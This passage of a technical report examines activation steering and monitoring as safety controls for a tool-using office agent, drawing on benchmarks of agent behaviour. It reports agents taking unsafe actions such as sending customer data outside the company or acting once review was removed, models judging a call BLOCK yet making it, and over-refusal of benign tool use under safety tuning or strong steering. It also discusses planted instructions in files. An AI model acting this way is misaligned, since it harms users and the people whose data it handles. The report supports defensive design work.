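The office agent may need restraint about payments, caution with attachments and a ban on sending drafts, all in the same step. The simplest approach is to add the steering vectors, but the strength of the push along each one then depends on the angles between them. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports cosine similarities between −0.45 and 0.46 among vectors for five conversational tones. If two vectors each have length one, adding them gives a push along each of 0.55 at a cosine of −0.45 and 1.46 at a cosine of 0.46, compared with 1 when either is used alone. The vectors also differ in length, so the longest can dominate the sum.

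Tool controls could easily over-steer in this way. Chen, Siu and colleagues' vectors for suppressing different tools had cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.64 with each other. Two such vectors of equal length, each applied at the strength tuned for it alone, would together push 1.3 to 1.6 times as far along each direction as intended.

Ghasemi and colleagues compared adding steering vectors with ORBIT, their method, which rotates the activation once toward a combined target. On Qwen 2.5 7B, addition raised the average tone score by 2.8 points out of ten when they steered one tone, 0.9 with two and 0.4 with three. ORBIT raised it by 2.9, 1.4 and 0.4. With three tones, ORBIT's gains were more balanced. It scored 0.59 on a measure that penalises leaving any tone behind, while addition scored −0.02. The researchers set the strength of the added vectors separately for every combination, and ORBIT's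 optional boost also needs a strength set for each one. Doing this for ten controls would mean covering 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

Subbiah and colleagues tried four ways of combining style vectors on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With two vectors at once, every method weakened each style by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale. With four, most methods produced little or none of the requested styles. The method with the most coherent output scales all the vectors to length one, averages them and multiplies the average by α. Each of n vectors therefore contributes with strength α/n, which explains part of the loss. Developers have to raise α whenever they add a control.

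Applying each vector at a different layer should reduce the interference, and *SYNC* (2026) cites earlier work in which it did. In Subbiah and colleagues' tests, however, it produced some of the least coherent text. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues had more success in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026). They steered models of 8 to 70 billion parameters to answer briefly and in another language, applying each vector at the layer and strength that had worked best for it alone. The combination worked when the two vectors were nearly perpendicular and became less reliable as they grew more similar.

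The results may differ because the teams set their steering strengths differently. Subbiah and colleagues had chosen the strongest setting for each vector that still kept the text coherent, which left no margin for adding a second vector. Language and length are also easier to separate than two writing styles. If the strength settings do explain the difference, developers who expect to combine controls should set each one well below the strength at which the text becomes incoherent.

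Another option is to combine controls in the prompt. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained one artificial input token for each behaviour and another that acts as "and" between them. For checkable requirements such as length, language and format, combining these tokens worked better than adding activation vectors or writing instructions, and using the tokens with written instructions worked better still. The "and" token also worked for behaviours and numbers of behaviours not used in its training.

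None of these experiments combined safety controls on an agent's tool calls. The overview *From Weights to Activations* (April 2026) describes combining controls reliably as an open challenge, and the later results haven't settled it.

### What to calibrate once and what to repeat

For a given model, developers can reasonably compute a direction once and try it in new contexts before collecting more examples. They should expect to recalibrate the strength when the agent moves from chat to tools, the model changes, or another control becomes active in the same step. They have to measure the shift because the best available forecast got even its sign wrong.

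Pinto required at least five strengths, covering at least a fourfold range on both sides of the EC50. At 40 trials per strength, five strengths take 200 runs for each control in each context. Ten controls in four contexts would take 8,000 runs, which automated tests in a simulated workplace could handle.

Developers also have to recheck side effects each time they change the steering strength. They can test general ability with the same questions every time, but tests of control and robustness have to match the context. For the payment control, those tests would include legitimate payments that the agent should still make and fraudulent invoices written to look routine. Developers can reuse the CAST repair as long as the vector and the model stay the same, but they would still have to test it at the new strength.

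## When a tool or context needs its own control

Recalibrating controls for every context is a lot of work, so the office agent's developers need to know which tools don't need their own. A general refusal or harm direction can make the agent hold back, but that isn't enough if holding back is the wrong response, or if an action is unsafe because of a fact the direction doesn't detect. Two benchmarks from September 2026 measure how agents handle such cases. Neither involved steering, so any conclusions about steering are partly inference.

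### When refusing is the mistake

*AURA-Eval* pairs scenarios that share a goal but differ in whether the agent can meet the request safely. In one pair, the user wants the computer shut down at midnight. If a video editor is open and the system warns of data loss, the agent should wait or check with the user, because shutting down would destroy work. If all the work is saved, the agent should shut the computer down.

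A scenario has a safe path if at least one available action does what the user asked and avoids the risk in question. A refusal never does what the user asked. It avoids the harm whether or not there is a safe path, but when there is one, refusing fails the user unnecessarily.

The researchers started with 157 recorded agent runs in which the risk came from ordinary work, not from an attacker. They cut each run off at a risky decision, had language models write variations, and kept those that a panel of models approved. This produced 1,249 scenarios, split almost evenly between the two kinds, with 408 matched pairs. Twenty models each wrote their next thought and action, and three judge models labelled the results. In validation, a panel of five judges matched human safety labels in 66 of 84 cases. The three judges were about as accurate across all label types, so small differences between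 models mean little.

| Models | Unsafe actions, no safe path | Unsafe actions, safe path | Refusals as a share of safe responses, safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five frontier models | 26.8–40.0% | 5.4–7.4% | 0.5–2.9% |
| Ten general open-weight models | 57.9–82.6% | 12.0–21.5% | 0.0–4.4% |
| Five safety-tuned models | 36.1–77.1% | 13.0–17.9% | 0.6–10.7% |

The frontier models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. When a safe path existed, Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely 5.4 percent of the time. Making it refuse everything would prevent those actions but also block nearly all of the other 94.6 percent. When no safe path existed, refusing was always safe, so a refusal direction would at least push the model toward an acceptable response. Even then, the frontier models most often proposed an alternative, which usually helps the user more.

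In one comparison, the extra caution from safety tuning helped only when the agent had no safe path and should have held back. In those scenarios, RealSafe-R1 32B acted unsafely 36.1 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a model of the same size without the safety tuning. With a safe path, the rates were nearly equal, at 13.0 and 12.8 percent, but refusals made up 10.7 percent of RealSafe's safe responses and 0.4 percent of the other model's. This is only one comparison, and it involves training rather than steering, but it suggests what a stronger general tendency to refuse might do.

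### Getting the agent to do something else

If the right response is a different action, steering must move the agent toward that action as well as away from the wrong one. When Gupta and colleagues steered Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B toward refusal, the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90 percent of benign ones. A gentler setting cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27 to 17 percent of harmful requests and left benign tool use unchanged.

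Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, tracked which of four actions models chose after steering: calling a tool, asking for information, answering directly or declining. They built a separate steering direction for each common type of mistake, such as calling a tool when the model should have asked for information, and used a router to decide when to apply each one.

On Phi-3.5-mini, the router selected 293 decisions for steering, of which 200 were wrong and 93 were already correct. Steering corrected 107 of the wrong decisions but changed another 46 to a different mistake. It also made 52 of the correct decisions wrong. Reporting only the net gain of 55 correct decisions would leave out both problems.

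They illustrate this with a flight-booking agent that was going to search for flights, but steering makes it ask the user for a detail instead. Asking is correct if the user left out the departure city. If no available tool can answer the question, asking is still a mistake, because the agent should decline. If the request was already complete, searching was correct and steering has introduced an error.

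Tailoring the direction to the type of mistake made a clear difference on this model. Steering with a direction meant for another type of mistake caused a net loss of 17 correct decisions, while a random direction gained 14. On Mistral 7B, however, tailored directions gained only 12 decisions, compared with an average of 29 for random directions.

There is also evidence that one general direction can encourage models to offer safe alternatives. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) prompted chat models to refuse harmful requests either bluntly or with an explanation and a safe suggestion. They used the difference in activations between the two kinds of refusal as an "alternative" direction and combined it with a refusal direction, shifting the emphasis from refusal to alternatives as the response progressed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of responses offering a safe alternative rose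 from 22.4 to 61.1 percent.

The share offering an unsafe alternative also rose, from about 2 to 13 percent. Qwen 2.5 7B, which already offered alternatives most of the time, didn't improve. An alternative in chat only has to be sensible advice, but the office agent has to choose a valid tool call with the right recipient, record or amount, and steering it to be generally constructive doesn't supply those details.

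### When one fact decides

In *SameFact*, a separate study from *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much changing a single fact affects a model's judgment of an action and whether it takes that action. Each of their 300 pairs keeps the task, the earlier results and a proposed tool call the same, and changes one fact from safe to unsafe. For example, the agent is about to send data to an outside recipient, and the terms of use either allow that delivery or allow only internal analysis.

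The facts are of four kinds, with 75 pairs each:

- Authorisation: whether a record shows that someone approved the action.
- Rule: whether an explicit rule permits it.
- Effect: what the action would actually do, such as granting control over production systems or only read access to a test dashboard.
- Scope or consent: whether the permission covers this audience or purpose.

The researchers asked six models to judge the proposed call as ALLOW or BLOCK. Separately, they had each model choose its next action, which could be the proposed call, a different call or stopping. They measured the fact's influence as

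Δ_judgment = P(BLOCK | unsafe) − P(BLOCK | safe)

Δ_action = P(call | safe) − P(call | unsafe)

For instance, Qwen3.8 27B made the proposed call in 100 percent of safe cases and 58 percent of unsafe ones, so its Δ_action was 42 points. A score of zero means the fact made no difference. The table gives the influence on judgment, then on action, in percentage points.

| Model | Authorisation | Rule | Effect | Scope or consent |
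|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 61.0 → 23.1 | 94.5 → 79.6 | 94.7 → 40.0 | 42.5 → 25.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 41.2 → 22.2 | 86.7 → 78.7 | 56.8 → 28.4 | 31.0 → 21.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.2 → 5.3 | 83.7 → 54.7 | 56.8 → 3.1 | 34.3 → 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.5 → 13.8 | 88.3 → 5.8 | 53.5 → 0.9 | 32.0 → 22.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 60.2 → 0.4 | 87.2 → 4.4 | 49.2 → 0.0 | 38.7 → 1.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.2 → 28.4 | 93.7 → 73.8 | 72.7 → 30.2 | 46.8 → 28.0 |

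The gap between verdict and action was clearest for facts about effects, which changed the verdict by about 50 points in Gemma, DeepSeek and GLM but changed the action by 3 points or less. Authorisation had less than half as much influence on the action as on the verdict in five of the six models. Explicit rules carried over to action best in four models but had almost no effect on what DeepSeek and GLM did. Scope and consent had relatively little influence even on the verdict.

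Overall, the models made between 58 and 98 percent of the unsafe calls. The setup probably encouraged this, since the prompt showed the proposed call and included an instruction to make it if it was the correct next step. The results therefore apply best to an agent that already has a next step in mind. Some unsafe versions were also debatable. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 120 pairs, and both judged the unsafe version clearly unsafe in 107.

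These pairs are hard for a general harm direction because both versions contain the same request and the same call, so any difference in the activations has to come from the fact that differs between them. Strengthening the model's judgment may not help either, because *Says Block, Still Acts* found a gap between judgment and action inside models.

In a follow-up, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a general change to the prompt. They presented the choice as a checkpoint, telling the model that its response was only a decision and that no tool would run. This increased the fact's influence on action in all six models, by 8 to 29 points on average. But when the checkpoint allowed only the proposed call or stopping, the models still chose the unsafe call in 31 to 72 percent of cases.

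A single detail can also change whether a frontier model acts safely. *AURA-Eval* took 86 cases in which an agent had acted safely and removed the chance for anyone to review the action before it took effect, and the agent then acted unsafely in 45 of them. Increasing the number of people or files affected had the same result in 14 of 78 cases. Some agents would have acted differently on a rerun anyway, but the lower rate in the second test suggests that chance explains only a minority of the changes in the first.

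In one of these scenarios, the user wants to send a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers to an outside marketing agency. When the user had asked for the file to be checked for sensitive data first, eight of nine models did not send it. In the altered version, the user approved sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and was then unavailable. All nine models sent the file, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 still treated privacy as a concern in its reasoning.

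That edit removed oversight and added an approval and a harmless-sounding description. Some people would say the user had authorised the transfer. Whether they are right depends on what the company has promised its customers, and a direction computed from generic harmful requests can't contain that information.

### Five questions to ask about a tool

These results suggest questions developers can ask before building anything. The evidence behind these questions varies, and none of the studies tested them together.

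1. **Is the safe response to stop, or to do something different?** Developers can take a few dozen realistic cases and write down what the agent should have done. If the answer is nearly always "nothing", a general direction is worth trying. If the answers include redacting a file or choosing another recipient, they need a control that specifies the alternative. This question rests on measurement: *AURA-Eval* shows that agents meet both situations, and Gupta and colleagues and Li and Li show how steering can stop a wrong action without producing the right one.

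2. **Does safety depend on a fact such as consent or authority?** If software can look the fact up, an external rule can check it without relying on the model to notice. If someone has to read and interpret the situation, a rule won't be enough, and developers should consider a tailored control. *SameFact* measured how poorly models act on such facts. Choosing a rule or a tailored control on that basis is an argument.

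3. **Does the harm come from one action or a sequence?** A control for one tool can miss harm spread over several steps, as the rules for single calls did in the tests of DART by Wang and colleagues. That favours a monitor covering the whole session. The missed attacks are a measured result, but nobody has compared a session-wide monitor with a set of well-built controls for individual tools.

4. **How costly is a false alarm?** For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures that Kwon and colleagues report imply that their gate opened on 77 percent of harmful prompts and about 2 percent of harmless ones. If one email in 1,000 were harmful, a gate this accurate would raise about 28 false alarms for every harmful email it caught. That would be intolerable if each alarm blocked the email, but it might be acceptable if the agent only received a reminder and carried on. Error rates can be measured, while the cost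 of an error depends on the company.

5. **Will the tool be used enough to repay the work?** Suppose a tailored control costs C a year, the agent uses the tool n times a year, and the control prevents a loss of L in a fraction p of those uses that a general control would have missed. It pays for itself if npL > C. With C at $5,000 and p at one in 10,000, an email control that prevents $500 losses needs 100,000 emails a year, while a deletion control that prevents $50,000 losses needs only 1,000 deletions. These numbers are invented, and p is very hard to estimate before deployment. This question rests entirely on argument.

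A general probe may still be useful when a tool or context needs its own control. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the harm signal carried over from chat to tools but had to be stronger there before the model refused. Developers could therefore use one probe for all tools and set a separate threshold for each.

### An office agent with three tools

Suppose the office agent can read files, send email and delete records. Its developers might answer the questions like this:

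| | Read files | Send email | Delete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response | Continue the task and ignore any instructions planted in the file | Redact, change the recipient, save a draft or ask | Wait for approval |
| Deciding fact | Whether text in the file is trying to direct the agent | Whether this recipient may have this information | Whether someone has approved deleting this record |
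| Source of harm | Usually a later action | One message or several | One deletion or many small ones |
| Cost of a false alarm | High, because most jobs involve reading | Moderate, but it adds up | Low, usually a short wait |
| Frequency of use | Constant | Daily | Occasional |
| Best fit | General direction | Tailored control | External rule |

For reading files, developers should use the general direction to detect planted instructions, not to trigger refusals. Such instructions look similar in an invoice and a meeting note, and DART's direction transferred to groups of tools it wasn't fitted on. When the monitor flags a file, the software can add a one-line reminder and let the agent continue. The reminder barely disrupted harmless work in tests by Wang and colleagues. Ordinary file permissions should still determine which folders the agent can open.

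Email has the strongest case for a tailored control because the right response varies, often with the content. The developers should start with written guidance, which is quick to change. Gupta and colleagues found that explicit safety reminders in the system prompt greatly reduced unsafe tool calls for some models. Among requests that Gemma 3 27B had refused in chat, 25 percent led to unsafe tool calls with a neutral prompt and 3 percent with the reminders. For Qwen3 14B, the shares were 63 and 39 percent.

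If guidance isn't enough, the developers can collect pairs of examples that differ in one fact, such as whether a customer has agreed to share their details, and use them to build a steering direction and a gate. Both examples in each pair need a correct action, so that the gate also learns when not to steer. This approach is reasonable to try but not established, since none of the studies discussed here steered an agent from sending a file to redacting it. A rule can handle the simpler part of the problem by holding any attachment addressed outside the company.

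For deletion, the software can check that an approval names the exact record to be deleted, and block the call if it doesn't. This works even if the model ignores the approval record, as GLM-4.7-Flash almost always did in *SameFact*. The rule should also count deletions across the session, or the agent could remove a whole database one approved-looking record at a time. If deleted records go to a recoverable archive first, a mistake does much less harm. The developers also have to make sure the agent can't bypass the check by reaching the database through another tool, such as a command line.

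### Unlimited contexts within one tool

The most serious objection to this approach is that one tool covers many kinds of situation. The office agent may email a customer, a regulator or a colleague on sick leave. It may be replying to a thread that somebody forwarded by accident, or sending figures that became confidential an hour ago. A control built for email therefore has to work for every possible email, and it can fail on an unfamiliar one just as a general direction can fail on an unfamiliar tool. The developers could divide email into smaller categories, but each would have fewer examples and still cover many different situations.

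One partial solution is to tailor controls to types of mistake, which vary less than tools and contexts do. An agent that chooses between four types of decision can pick the wrong type in only 12 ways (4 × 3), however many tools it has. Li and Li found that three of these accounted for about 78 percent of errors on Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering with a direction for each of the three corrected 92 decisions and made 13 correct ones wrong. Developers might reuse a small set of such directions across many tools and contexts.

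Separate controls for each tool or context would still need a gate that recognises which mistake the agent is about to make, which is hard because contexts vary endlessly. On Phi-3.5-mini, even with the router's confidence threshold raised to 0.9, steering broke more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to. The classes of decision are also very broad. For example, "called a tool when it should have asked" doesn't cover an email with the right text and the wrong attachment.

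An external rule avoids the problem only for the facts it checks. For example, it can check whether a deletion has a matching approval, regardless of what else is in the session. No similar check can determine whether an email is appropriate, so the developers may have to limit what the email tool can do. They could restrict outside recipients to an approved list, cap the number of recipients, and hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. The delay would apply even to emails nobody had anticipated, but it would help only if someone was watching the outbox and could stop a message.
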